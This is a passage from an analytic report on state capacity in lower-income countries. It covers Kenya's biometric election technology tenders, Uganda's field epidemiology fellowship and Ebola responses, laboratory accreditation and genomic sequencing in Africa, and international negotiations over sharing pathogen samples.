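The commission sought a different system for the 2022 election and received five bids. In September 2021, the procurement review board, which hears complaints about public tenders, told it to write a new tender document. The contract, worth about KSh 4 billion, went to the Dutch-registered company Smartmatic, and The Standard reported that another firm, Risk Africa Innovatis, was preparing an appeal. In a case that led to a High Court judgment in May 2022, petitioners claimed that the commission had cancelled a first tender and then given the contract to the same firm, without consulting the public (Kenya Law, 2022).

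The August 2022 election went more smoothly. The commission said about 200 of its roughly 46,000 kits had failed, and it let staff in some areas use the printed register. It also posted images of the polling station result forms on a public website, and news organisations added up the votes themselves. William Ruto beat Odinga by less than two percentage points, and four of the seven commissioners disowned the result.

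The Supreme Court again ordered access to the servers, supervised by its own staff. Odinga's lawyers complained that they saw too little. The judges found no credible evidence that anyone had tampered with the forms during transmission and unanimously upheld the result. The posted forms probably mattered as much as the servers, because party agents could compare each image with the paper copy from their polling station without needing the supplier's cooperation.

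### The disputed tender for 2027

Kenya will hold its next general election in August 2027. Litigants sued over an alleged extension of Smartmatic's contract, but in August 2026 the electoral commission invited international bids to supply, install, test, support and maintain a new system, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

Galadirel Investments, a Kenyan company, complained to the procurement review board on 14 August. The Nation newspaper reported its allegation that the tender requirements mirrored the experience and past achievements of Miru Systems, a South Korean election technology company. Rigathi Gachagua, an opposition party leader, alleged that the commission had already chosen Miru and was only pretending to hold a competition. The commission called the claim that it had tailored the tender speculative. It also said that Galadirel had not identified any requirement that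 gave Miru an unfair advantage, according to Citizen Digital's *IEBC admits error in new election system tender*. On 20 August the commission suspended the purchase of both election technology and ballot papers while the board considered the complaint.

The board ruled in early September that the allegation of tailoring was not proved. But it found the tender document unclear on several points, including how bids would be scored and, according to Walter (2026) in *IEBC ordered to review & amend election systems tender*, the ownership of the hardware and technology. It ordered the commission to publish a corrected version and give bidders at least seven days to respond.

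Six companies bid, at prices from US$11.5 million to US$171.8 million, according to Diarra (2026) in *Kenya Election Tender Bids Range to US$172M*. The fifteenfold gap suggests that the bidders had different ideas of what they were supposed to supply. Around the start of December the commission chose Miru at KSh 14.3 billion, although press reports in August had described the tender as worth KSh 6.5 billion. Gachane reported in *IEBC commissioners divided as Miru Systems wins election technology tender* that a meeting to explain the choice failed because too few people attended. A petitioner asked a court to block the contract and order a new procurement.

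Laxton, a rival bidder that had also competed for the 2022 contract, then went to the review board, which paused the award about a week into December. The commission said it had rejected Laxton's KSh 10.37 billion bid because the company had altered the quantities in the price schedules. According to Ngugi (2026), in *IEBC Defends Election Technology as Miru Tender Hits Legal Wall*, Laxton replied that it had followed the commission's own clarifications. As of 8 December 2026, the commission could not sign a contract with Miru, with eight months left before the vote.

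Miru's selection is consistent with Gachagua's allegation but does not prove it. An experienced company may well win a tender that requires experience, and the board examined the claim and rejected it. The repeated delays are better documented. Review boards and courts protect fair competition, and in 2026 the board's intervention produced a clearer tender, but these reviews take time that the commission needs for testing and training. Too little testing contributed to the failures of 2013, and a shortage of time was the commission's reason for skipping competition before 2017.

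### Does the technology reduce fraud?

Cheeseman and colleagues argue that digital election systems do less than expected in the countries that most need help. They compared Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda, all former British colonies with similar electoral systems, using observers' reports, surveys and their own election observation. Fingerprint checks can stop impersonation and double voting, but not bribery, intimidation or a ruling party's advantage in money. Uganda's equipment worked well in the 2016 election, but police arrested the main opposition candidate and turnout in some ruling-party strongholds was implausibly high. In Mozambique in 2014, the government suppressed registration in opposition areas by sending them poor equipment and badly trained teams.

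They also argue that the technology needs the strong administration it is supposed to replace, because somebody has to charge the batteries, protect the servers, train temporary staff and repair whatever breaks. An electoral commission that buys a device for every polling station has less to spend elsewhere, and donors may cut their funding for domestic observers. Opposition parties that trust the machines may put less effort into placing their own agents at polling stations. If the machines then fail, the older checks are weaker than they would otherwise have been.

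Cheeseman and colleagues concede that many of these elections would probably have been no better without the technology, and that Ghana gained from it. But a comparison of four countries cannot easily separate the effects of the technology from those of politics. Ghana, for example, had a freer political system and a more trusted electoral commission than Kenya before either country bought biometric kits.

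A field experiment in Ghana, another lower-middle-income country, provides firmer evidence on part of the argument. In 2012 Ghana placed newly bought identification machines in all 26,000 of its polling stations. Golden, Ofosu and Sonnet (2021), in *Biometric Identification Machine Failure and Electoral Fraud*, worked with the country's main coalition of domestic observers. They sampled polling stations in each of 60 constituencies across four regions and randomly assigned observers to 1,292 of the stations. About 1,000 others, without observers, served as the comparison group.

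Machines broke down at some point in about 17 per cent of the stations with an observer and in about a third of those without one. Observers were assigned to stations at random, so their presence probably caused the difference. Golden and colleagues suspect sabotage, since someone trying to cheat can steal the spare batteries or leave a machine to overheat in the sun. Breakdowns were also more common in closely fought constituencies, where extra votes matter more. Signs of fraud, such as more ballots in the box than people who had voted, appeared more often where machines had failed, especially where no observer was present.

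The comparison may be flawed because observers watched the machines all day, while at the other stations researchers asked party agents after the polls closed, and the agents might have exaggerated. But the observers reported more problems of most other kinds, so Golden and colleagues argue that the difference in method is unlikely to explain the result. Their paper is an unfinished draft.

The experiment did not measure whether biometric machines reduce fraud, because every station had a machine and there was no group without one to compare. The link between breakdowns and fraud is only an association, since the people who sabotaged machines may have planned to cheat anyway, and badly run stations may have both problems. Golden and colleagues infer that working machines prevent some fraud, which is plausible, but their design could not show it.

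The experiment does support one part of Cheeseman and colleagues' argument. Human observers made the machines more reliable, so a country that pays for machines by cutting observers may get less from both. The experiment did not test whether buying machines causes governments, donors or parties to neglect observers and agents, because the researchers decided where observers went.

*Biometric technology for voter identification*, Effah and Debrah's study of Ghana's 2012 election, found that reliable identification depends on intensive training for officials and a live connection between registration centres and the national register, as well as on the device. After the election, Ghana's commission gave its staff more training and wrote rules for voters whom the machines did not recognise, partly because courts had ordered changes. Far fewer problems occurred in 2016, even though the commission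 had a new and less trusted chair. This is a better sign of durable capacity than the purchase of the machines, because the commission fixed its own procedures and the improvement lasted through a change of leadership.

### Paying for a system and being able to inspect it

Kenya has moved from Safran Morpho to Smartmatic and may move to Miru, so it is not simply locked in to one supplier. Five or six companies compete each time. But each change involves buying much of the system again, which is expensive, and Kenyan officials have to learn the new company's design from the beginning.

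Kenya has found it harder to examine its election systems than to replace them. The state paid for the system used in the 2017 election, and its own commission ran the vote, but neither the Supreme Court nor the public could check what had happened on the servers. Paying for a system gives a state control over the budget and, usually, possession of the devices. To inspect the system, the state also needs a contract that gives it access to the software and logs, technical staff who can interpret them, and officials willing to open them to a court.

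The evidence from 2017 does not settle which of these was missing. Passanti and Pommerolle stress the company's control of technical knowledge. Cheeseman and colleagues put more weight on politics, and report that commissioner Roselyn Akombe, and later the chair, Wafula Chebukati, complained of government interference in the commission's work. A commission under political pressure might have kept its servers closed even if its own staff had written all the software. In 2022 the commission still relied on a foreign supplier but published the forms and allowed supervised access, which gives some support to the political explanation.

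Still, better contracts would remove one obstacle. Scholars whom Passanti and Pommerolle cite recommend software that outsiders can inspect, public involvement in choosing and evaluating it, and a local community of computer scientists who build up experience. The commission has said that its 2027 tender requires 40 per cent local content, partly to promote the transfer of skills, which is an improvement on 2017, when there was no such arrangement. But a supplier could probably meet much of a spending target by hiring Kenyan firms for transport and field support, without teaching anyone how the software works. More fundamentally, the review board found that, after three elections with biometric technology, the commission had issued a tender that did not make clear who would own the system.

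## Training disease investigators and accrediting laboratories in Africa

Kenya's electoral commission bought machines that few of its staff could examine, whereas donors to African public health have put more of their effort into people's skills. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the World Health Organization (WHO) and African health ministries have trained officials to investigate outbreaks, helped hospital laboratories to produce reliable results and, more recently, equipped laboratories to sequence the genomes of viruses and bacteria. Uganda, a lower-income state, is a useful case because its investigators have faced three Ebola outbreaks since 2022.

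### Learning the job by investigating outbreaks

To find out why an unusual number of people have fallen ill, an investigator first writes a case definition, such as fever with bleeding in one district since the start of the month. The investigator then searches clinics and homes for everyone who fits it, records when and where each person fell ill, and compares them with healthy neighbours. If most of the sick attended the same funeral and few of the healthy did, officials know whose contacts to trace.

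These steps are hard to carry out in a frightened village with incomplete records, so field epidemiology training programmes have health officials learn by doing the work inside their own ministry, under a mentor. More than 65 countries have such a programme (Harris, Kadobera and colleagues, 2022, *Improving the effectiveness of Field Epidemiology Training Programs*). The US CDC usually supplies the initial funding and advisers, and the programmes are modelled on its Epidemic Intelligence Service, which trains American outbreak investigators. District and regional staff take shorter courses, while a two-year course trains national specialists.

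Uganda's two-year Public Health Fellowship Program began in 2015. Its fellows spend ten weeks in a classroom and the rest working for the health ministry in Kampala and travelling to outbreaks. Among other tasks, each fellow must investigate an outbreak, evaluate a disease-reporting system and calculate what an outbreak cost. Each mentor works with a single fellow, according to *Uganda Public Health Fellowship Program's Contributions to the National HIV and TB Programs*.

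Uganda's fellowship admits only people who already have a master's degree, whereas trainees in most African programmes study for one during the training. Harris and colleagues, who came mostly from the CDC, the fellowship and the ministry, think this may be the main reason the programme was useful in the pandemic, since fellows could leave for an outbreak without missing an exam. The fellowship also shares a floor with the ministry's emergency operations centre, so alerts reach the fellows directly.

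Some of the fellows' findings have gone directly to people who could use them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, fellows investigated outbreaks in prisons, found that masks protected prisoners better than other measures, and recommended that prisons make sure everyone had one. When a rumour spread that fully vaccinated people were dying of Covid in Ugandan hospitals, fellows studied 800 infected people, half of them hospital patients. None of the hospital patients were fully vaccinated, and the ministry publicised this on social media.

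### Where the graduates work and who pays

Fellows had investigated 191 outbreaks by September 2021, and 65 people had graduated by 2022. The number of graduates had reached 130 by 2026, according to *Ministry of Health integrates US trained epidemiologists*, a report by HEJNU, a network of Ugandan health journalists.

Whether the Ugandan state has gained these skills depends on where the graduates went. Harris and colleagues recorded jobs for 64 of the first 65, of whom 46 (72 per cent) worked for the ministry or its partners. Those partners include district health offices and the agriculture ministry, but also WHO's Uganda office, the International Rescue Committee and several non-profit organisations, so the share on the government payroll was below 72 per cent. The published figures do not show how far below.

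The ministry has no reserved career path for graduates, though it opened posts for epidemiologists at seven of its 14 regional hospitals in 2021. In 2026 it began hiring 19 new graduates under a December 2025 agreement with the United States. It also started checking which earlier graduates now working for non-governmental organisations it should hire. Daniel Kyabayinze, the ministry's director of public health, told HEJNU that some graduates had left for jobs abroad and that Uganda might need 20 years to have enough graduates.

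Figures from other countries vary widely. *A scoping review on how field epidemiology training programs are addressing regional and global health priorities* reports that Mozambique assigned every graduate to its national health system, while in South Africa 58 per cent worked for the government and 27 per cent for non-governmental groups. Sources give at least three figures for Ghana. The same review cites a 2019 study in which the health service had not placed 14 of 70 graduates anywhere. *Needs assessment of the advanced Ghana field epidemiology and laboratory training program* reports that 80 to 90 per cent of 192 graduates were still serving in government ministries. *Preparedness of the Ghana Health Service for field epidemiology and applied biostatistics* cites a retention rate of 68 per cent and adds that many African programmes keep fewer than half. Researchers evidently count different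 graduates at different times, so a retention rate means little unless it is clear who was counted and when.

The United States has paid for almost all of Uganda's fellowship through its programmes against HIV and malaria, so all fellows have to work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria projects, although the outbreaks they investigate range from anthrax to food poisoning. Training one specialist costs about 380 million shillings (US$100,000), according to the fellowship's director, Alex Riolexus Ario.

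Uganda has taken over more of the fellowship's teaching than of its funding. Ario, a Ugandan official, also heads the National Institute of Public Health, which houses the fellowship. Three of the first ten graduates stayed on as technical staff, and a later one became a field supervisor, working alongside a resident CDC adviser. If the Americans left, Uganda would still have people who could run the course, but it would need to find money for stipends and travel.

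### Ebola in Uganda in 2022, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 a 34-year-old nurse at Uganda's national referral hospital in Kampala developed a fever. He went to several health facilities and a traditional healer, according to WHO (2025), and died on 29 January without a diagnosis. The hospital routinely takes samples from people who die with signs of a viral haemorrhagic fever. Less than 12 hours after the samples arrived, a government laboratory found Sudan virus, which is related to the better-known Ebola virus and has no licensed vaccine or treatment. *Rapid laboratory confirmation of the 2025 Sudan virus disease (SVD)* describes how staff ruled out four other viruses and ran four parallel tests before reporting the result.

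The nurse had already infected relatives and health workers, and a chain of infection with no known link to him appeared later. Cases occurred in three cities. Even so, Uganda ended the outbreak in less than three months, with 14 confirmed and probable cases and four deaths. Health workers followed 534 contacts, according to WHO's *Uganda declares end of Ebola outbreak* (2025).

The previous outbreak of the same virus, in 2022, was much worse, with 164 cases and 77 deaths in nine districts. The first known patient fell ill on 8 August that year, but tests did not confirm the virus until 19 September. Six fellows and two supervisors left for the affected district the next morning, according to *Uganda's Public Health Fellows And Graduates Help Stem an Ebola Outbreak*, an account by IANPHI, the international association of public health institutes. By then the virus had been spreading for six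 weeks, whereas in 2025 the laboratory result came only nine or ten days after the nurse's first symptoms.

Early detection probably made the investigators' task easier in 2025, but it came from testing the dead, not from the fellowship. Henry Kyobe Bosa, the army colonel and epidemiologist who led the response, also credited drugs. He told Madad (2025), in *Containing Ebola in a Shifting World*, that without remdesivir left over from 2022, the response probably would not have saved all ten patients who reached treatment centres alive. Researchers started a trial of an experimental vaccine four days after the government declared the outbreak. Uganda had also dealt with four Sudan virus outbreaks between 2000 and 2012, before the fellowship existed.

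Uganda also had outside help in 2025. WHO mobilised 129 Ugandan and foreign staff and provided supplies, training and quality checks for testing more than 1,500 samples. It initially contributed US$1 million, compared with US$27 million in 2022, according to Global Press Journal. *Public health round-up* reports that WHO had released another US$2 million by mid-February. The United States was cutting its health aid at the time. The lower spending does not prove that Uganda had become more self-sufficient, because an outbreak with 14 cases costs less to fight than one with 164.

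In May 2026, tests found Bundibugyo virus, another relative of Ebola virus, in Uganda during a large outbreak in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo. By 5 June, Uganda had 19 confirmed cases, 14 of them imported, and two deaths, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). In August, WHO's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026) reported that Uganda had gone 42 days without a new confirmed case.

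Uganda can evidently investigate and contain Ebola in an emergency, which is one part of the definition of durable capacity. The other parts remain untested because it has not had to do so without American support for training its investigators. The fellowship also leaves gaps. Fellows train in the ministry, but early patients in both Sudan virus outbreaks went to private clinics outside it, which did not recognise the disease.

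Trained investigators have limits in ordinary outbreaks too. Mpox reached 100 of Uganda's 146 districts between July 2024 and April 2025, with 5,725 confirmed cases and 40 deaths. Fellows carried out 36 projects during the response, including outbreak investigations in prisons and fishing communities, a dashboard that combined laboratory and case data, and mentoring for about 160 health workers. Migisha, Kwesiga and colleagues, who are all from the fellowship, describe these projects as contributions in *Contributions of the Uganda Public Health Fellowship Program* (2026) and do not claim that they changed the course of the epidemic.

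Almost nobody has compared countries or districts with trained investigators to similar ones without them, so it is hard to say how Uganda would have done without the fellowship. Harris and colleagues believe that contact tracing and airport screening for Covid would have gone ahead anyway, but most of the outbreak investigations and studies would not. This is plausible, since the fellowship supplied most of the ministry's trained field epidemiologists, but it is the opinion of people who ran or funded the programme. They also say they cannot compare Uganda's programme with others, because few others publish an account of their organisation or results.

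Evaluations elsewhere often rely on similar testimony. *Evaluation of field epidemiology training programs* summarises a study of Eastern Mediterranean countries in which more than two-thirds of graduates rated their own skills as good in many field activities. Seven of ten technical advisers said the programme had greatly improved outbreak investigation in their country. Graduates and advisers know the work well, but both have reasons to judge the programme favourably.

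### How a laboratory earns its stars

Investigators depend on laboratories to determine whether a patient has Ebola, malaria or something else. A laboratory with good equipment can still produce wrong results if staff mislabel samples, store chemicals at the wrong temperature or never check their machines. In 2009 WHO's African office and its partners launched a training programme to deal with such problems, Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA), which teaches management more than laboratory technique.

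The process begins with a baseline audit. Auditors visit the laboratory and work through a WHO checklist of 111 questions in 12 sections, covering areas such as staffing, equipment, stock, record-keeping and the handling of mistakes. Each fully positive answer earns two, three or five points, and the percentage of the 258 available points determines the laboratory's star rating. *Progressing beyond SLMTA* gives the thresholds as 55 per cent for one star, 65 for two, 75 for three, 85 for four and 95 for five.

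Managers and quality officers then attend three workshops spread over a year or more. Between workshops they teach their colleagues and carry out improvement projects, often with help from a visiting mentor. A project might aim to halve the number of samples the laboratory rejects because a clinic labelled them badly. Staff count the rejections, change the form or the training, and count again. In two Nigerian reference laboratories described in *Improving quality in national reference laboratories*, the workshops came about eight months apart and the programme lasted two years and seven months. Auditors also visited between workshops to find the remaining gaps.

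After the last workshop, an exit audit uses the same checklist to give the laboratory a new rating. The stars are a step towards ISO 15189, the international standard for the quality and competence of medical laboratories. An accreditation body sends its own assessors to decide whether a laboratory meets that standard. WHO's star certificates expire after two years, according to *Implementation of the World Health Organization Regional Office for Africa Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation*. A laboratory is supposed to apply for its next audit six months before then.

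A certificate that expires and requires an outside auditor's visit is harder to imitate than a strategy document or an organisation chart. The auditor asks for the temperature log and the record of the last error, which a laboratory that has stopped doing the work will struggle to produce. In Kenya, the exit auditors were certified by the national accreditation service and had never worked with the laboratories they audited, so the laboratories had an outside check without auditors from abroad.

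### What happened to the scores

By the end of 2013, 617 laboratories in 47 countries, 23 of them African, had joined SLMTA, according to *Evidence from 617 laboratories in 47 countries for SLMTA-driven improvement*. In Burundi, all six participating laboratories began without a star, and their median score rose from 24 to 64 per cent. Three ended with two stars, one with one star and two with none. In Botswana, an upper-middle-income state, the first eight laboratories had a median score of 54 per cent at the start, and the seven that completed an exit audit had a median of 71 per cent.

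These are large gains on a scale where ten points are worth a star, but the figures may overstate the programme's effect. Laboratories that struggle are less likely to complete an exit audit, and no exit scores appear for the two groups that joined in Botswana in 2011 and 2012. WHO also revised its checklist in 2012, partway through the Nigerian programme, so the first and last scores there do not measure exactly the same thing. In Kenya, uncertified auditors did the baseline audits, and the researchers left those results out of their analysis.

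A higher score could also reflect general improvement, as money for HIV treatment was flowing into African laboratories in the same years. But in Botswana, the laboratories that joined in 2011 started with a median of 54 per cent, the same as the first group a year earlier, which suggests that laboratories were not improving while they waited to join. This evidence is weak because the groups were small and included different kinds of laboratory.

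Few studies of SLMTA include a proper comparison group. *Using standard and institutional mentorship models to implement SLMTA in Kenya* compares two ways of mentoring, but in only eight laboratories, all of which took part in the programme. *Assessing the outcome of Strengthening Laboratory Management Towards Accreditation (SLMTA)* (Sisay, Mindaye and colleagues, 2015) uses data collected in Addis Ababa over a few months in 2014, which makes it difficult to separate the programme's effect from earlier differences between laboratories.

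A better design would have cost little. Rwanda enrolled its laboratories in three groups of five, in 2010, 2011 and 2013 (Nzabahimana, Sebasirimu and colleagues, 2014, *Innovative strategies for a successful SLMTA country programme*). With staggered enrolment like this, auditors could score every laboratory at the start, choose at random which go first, and use the others as a comparison group until they enrol.

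Follow-up after the programme has been short. The auditors in Kenya returned in August 2012, a year after the exit audit, and those in Nigeria returned after nine months. Neither interval is long enough to show how laboratories cope with a change of government or a good manager's retirement. The United States was also still spending heavily on health in Kenya, so the auditors there could test how laboratories fare after a course ends, but not after assistance ends.

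WHO's African office designed the star scheme for any laboratory in the region, and its planners hoped to enrol 2,500 by 2020. By April 2019 auditors had visited 314 laboratories in 20 countries, about an eighth of the target, according to *Review of the Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation (SLIPTA)*. The most common rating was two stars. Only 28 laboratories had four or five stars, and 37 had none.

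Few of the laboratories that went through the training seem to have had an official audit under the scheme. Rwanda had put 15 laboratories through SLMTA workshops by 2013, but the scheme had audited only two there by 2019. *Strengthening Laboratory Management Towards Accreditation* (Mothabeng, Maruta and colleagues, 2012) reports that staff from 18 of Lesotho's 19 laboratories took part in the training. The scheme had audited six laboratories there. Some strong laboratories may have skipped the star ratings and gone straight to ISO 15189, so the low numbers do not prove that quality fell. But with so few official audits, much of the evidence for lasting improvement comes from audits within the training programme, and nobody knows how many of the original 617 laboratories would keep their stars today.

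The scores also don't show whether patients get correct results more often, because the checklist mainly measures how staff run a laboratory. A more direct test is to send each laboratory samples whose contents only the sender knows and count the errors.

### Machines that depend on imports

Sequencing a virus or bacterium means reading its genetic code, which lets scientists tell strains apart, work out how an outbreak spread and notice worrying mutations. Unlike interviews or temperature logs, sequencing requires costly machines and a steady supply of reagents, the chemicals used up in every run.

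In October 2020 Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, launched the Africa Pathogen Genomics Initiative with governments, foundations and companies. It aimed first to sequence more coronavirus samples and, in the longer term, to use the same laboratories for other diseases, according to *Unlocking the Potential of Genomic Data to Inform Typhoid Fever Control Policy*. The initiative provides machines to national laboratories, trains people to run them and analyse the data, and links the laboratories in a network. It targets 20 countries, according to *Technological Barriers to Routine Genomic Surveillance for Vaccine Development Against SARS-CoV-2*. Regional centres, including those in Nigeria, Senegal and Uganda, also process samples for countries that cannot sequence their own, such as South Sudan.

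Pooling the work in this way suits countries with few samples, but the regional centres rely on foreign suppliers. SeqAfrica, a project to track drug-resistant bacteria, set out at the start of 2020 to buy two sequencers for its centres in Nigeria and Tanzania. Only one company then supplied in Africa the type of machine it wanted. *SeqAfrica* records that the two contract negotiations took eight and 11 months, and that another nine to ten months passed before the machines were working. The laboratories waited at least 17 months, even though the project had money, trained partners and an urgent need for the machines.

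A working sequencer needs a steady supply of reagents. *The Case for Genomic Surveillance in Africa* describes high prices, customs delays and few local vendors. It adds that many laboratories depend on project grants and may lose staff or stop sequencing when a grant ends. Local production is small. Egypt, a lower-middle-income state, imported reagents worth US$131 million and exported US$1.5 million worth, according to *Strengthening Biomedical Research and Healthcare in Africa Through Localized Reagent Production*. Sequencers generally accept only their own maker's reagents, so a laboratory that wants to change suppliers may have to replace its machine as well. This supplier lock-in is stricter than that of Kenya's electoral commission, which could at least change companies between elections.

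Skilled staff are also scarce. *Assessment of the pathogen genomics landscape highlights disparities and challenges* found that East African countries depend heavily on outside organisations to sequence bacteria and analyse the data, partly because they lack local experts. Sending samples abroad can delay results during an outbreak and leave a country unsure who controls its data. Most of this evidence comes from reviews and project reports, which explain why sequencing stops but are less clear about how often it does.

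### Omicron and the travel bans

South Africa, an upper-middle-income state, has come closest to having all the necessary people, machines and money. In November 2021 staff at a private laboratory there noticed that a common Covid test was failing to detect one of the virus's genes in many positive samples. Researchers in the country's sequencing network read the genomes and found a heavily mutated variant, which scientists in Botswana also identified at about the same time. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November, and two days later WHO named it Omicron.

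The speed of this work owed a lot to decades of research on HIV and tuberculosis, which had left South Africa with experienced virologists and well-equipped universities. The government had also put its own money into the sequencing network in 2020. A lower-income state that received its first sequencer during the pandemic had neither advantage, so South Africa's work on Omicron is a poor guide to what a sequencer alone can achieve.

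By the time WHO named the variant, Britain had announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. The European Union and the United States soon imposed their own restrictions. Dutch officials then found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

The bans also threatened the sequencing that had found the variant. Tulio de Oliveira, who helped lead it, warned within days that reagents were not arriving because so few planes were landing, and that his laboratories could soon run out. South Africa had the skills and much of the funding, but it could not sequence for long without imported supplies.

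The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly. Governments elsewhere could see that a country that had weaker laboratories, or had waited a few weeks to report, would have avoided most of the harm.

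## Virus samples and what countries receive for sharing them

South Africa lost flights and laboratory supplies because it reported Omicron quickly, and it had been promised nothing in return. Fifteen years earlier, Indonesia, then a lower-middle-income state, had complained that foreign companies could turn the influenza samples it sent abroad into vaccines it did not expect to be able to afford. It stopped sending the samples. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which manufacturers help pay for laboratories and disease surveillance in poorer countries, and governments are now trying to extend that arrangement to other diseases.

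### Indonesia withholds its bird flu samples

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For decades, national laboratories had sent viruses from patients to a few specialised laboratories in WHO's influenza network. Those laboratories looked for worrying mutations and prepared strains from which companies could make vaccines. No binding contract governed what the companies did with the strains.

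By the end of 2006, Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. The strain spreads poorly between people but kills many of those it infects. That December, Indonesia stopped sending samples to the WHO. Two months later it said it would share them only with groups that agreed not to use them commercially, according to *Indonesia to resume sharing H5N1 samples with WHO* (2007), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

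Indonesia's government feared that companies in rich countries would sell it vaccines made from its own viruses at prices it could not pay. According to Irwin, an academic who studied the negotiations, it also worried that foreign scientists would patent strains it regarded as its sovereign property. Sedyaningsih, Isfandari and colleagues (2008) set out the official position in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism*, arguing that each country may decide whether to share its viruses. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, wanted every sample to come with a material transfer agreement, a contract setting out the provider's rights (interview reproduced in BioEd Online's *Siti Fadilah Supari*).

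David Heymann, WHO's head of communicable diseases, replied in August 2007 that Indonesia was "putting the public health security of the whole world at risk", as CIDRAP reported. Without current samples, scientists could not easily tell whether the virus was adapting to people or whether a planned vaccine would still work. The objection was sound, but it did not address Indonesia's complaint about who would get the vaccine. H5N1 did not start a pandemic in those years, so nobody learned how much harm the missing samples might have done.

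In February 2007 Indonesia agreed to resume sharing virus samples and WHO agreed to work on developing countries' access to vaccines. A large meeting in November 2007 ended without a solution, and by May 2008 Indonesia had sent only a few samples. Indonesia then promised to put genetic sequences in a new public database. Experts welcomed this but warned that actual viruses would be more useful (CIDRAP's *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data* (2008)). The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, had meanwhile asked a working group to draft standard terms for sharing viruses, and the talks took four years.

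### What the 2011 framework settled

The World Health Assembly unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Every member state is expected to send samples to WHO's network from people infected with any influenza virus that could cause a pandemic. This is a political commitment, because the framework is a resolution and not a treaty. WHO does not pay countries per sample, and a country can receive help even if it has never had a case.

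Companies have firmer obligations. Makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and tests that use the network pay WHO a combined US$28 million a year, originally set at about half of the network's running costs. Anyone outside the network who wants samples must sign a contract with WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating a tenth of its output during a pandemic, reserving a tenth for WHO at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

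Part of the money pays for the framework's secretariat. In 2012 WHO's executive board decided that about 70 per cent of the rest should go to preparedness, such as laboratories and disease surveillance in countries that lack them, and about 30 per cent to a reserve for responding to a pandemic. This leaves less than US$20 million a year for preparedness, spread across dozens of countries.

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that companies have paid US$350 million so far, which WHO has used to support 86 countries. WHO has also signed more than 100 contracts, some with research institutions, that secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Eleven per cent is much better than nothing, but well over a third of the world's people live in lower-income states. The contracts are also untested,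 because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011.

There is less evidence about what the preparedness money achieved. WHO's final report on its first spending plan found significant progress (Branigan 2018, *WHO Report Shows Global Progress On Influenza Preparedness Response*). The head of Egypt's drug regulator credits the framework with helping his agency become the first in Africa to reach the third level of WHO's maturity scale for both medicines and vaccines. A Bolivian laboratory chief says it improved diagnosis and staff training across the national network. But WHO was assessing its own programme, and the officials were praising a body that funds their work. Because the money has never stopped, it is unclear which laboratories would keep working without it.

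The framework does have one advantage over most assistance, which is that its income does not depend on a donor's annual budget, because companies pay for using a network they need.

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 probably contributed to this result too. Rich countries had ordered most of the early vaccine in advance, which gave other governments a new reason to want guarantees. The dispute over Indonesia's refusal had already put virus sharing on the Assembly's agenda two years before the pandemic.

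### The unfinished annex

The framework covers only influenza, so when Covid-19 began, WHO had no similar contracts with the companies making coronavirus vaccines. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to cover other pathogens. Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and the agreement cannot enter into force without it.

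Negotiators missed the first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two proposals, a "federated" model from the Africa Group and a "hybrid" model from the European Union. Under both, a national laboratory that found a new virus would give the sample a permanent identifier. Before it sent the sample to a specialised laboratory, the two laboratories would sign a binding agreement on its use. The identifier would stay attached to any genetic sequence derived from the sample, so that others could trace where it came from.

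The main disagreement is about control of the data. Under the African proposal, the country that found the virus would keep the samples and raw sequences or choose who hosts them. Users would have to accept terms before getting access. The European proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases through shared rules, with several routes of access. High-income countries want drug companies to have open access to sequences, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2026) from Geneva's Graduate Institute.

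Negotiators also disagree about when companies should take on obligations. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft contracts that would bind users as soon as they obtained a pathogen. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that such terms would slow early research, burden small firms and encourage people to avoid the system. The worry is reasonable because most research never leads to a product. But if companies only promised to negotiate later, they would already have the sample by then, and poorer countries would be back in the position Indonesia objected to. Under the African proposal, manufacturers would set aside 20 per cent of their output in an emergency, half as donations and half at cost, and WHO would distribute it by need.

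Nearly all the regional blocs called for contracts at the start of the September 2026 session (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Countries' positions converged somewhat at that session, but they reached no consensus on which laboratories and databases would take part, or even on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). At the end of the next round, on 13 November, they renewed their commitment to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

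### Samples and data in the American health deals

The United States has withdrawn from WHO and takes no part in these talks. Since December 2025 it has instead signed health aid agreements with more than 30 countries, many of them African, and has asked for samples and data alongside them. In its template, the U.S. Government asked for samples within five days of detecting a pathogen, for 25 years.

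Malawi, a low-income state, got somewhat shorter terms in January 2026. The U.S. State Department's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2026) requires Malawi, for seven years, to begin sending samples within seven days of an American request. The United States may pass them to as many as ten American companies or institutions and must notify Malawi when it does. If a drug or vaccine comes "primarily" from Malawi's samples, Malawi's requests come immediately after American domestic need, subject to available funds, and the United States will try to match the price it pays itself. If Malawi fails to share, the United States may reduce its health aid. If Malawi ends the agreement, the United States can keep using what it already has.

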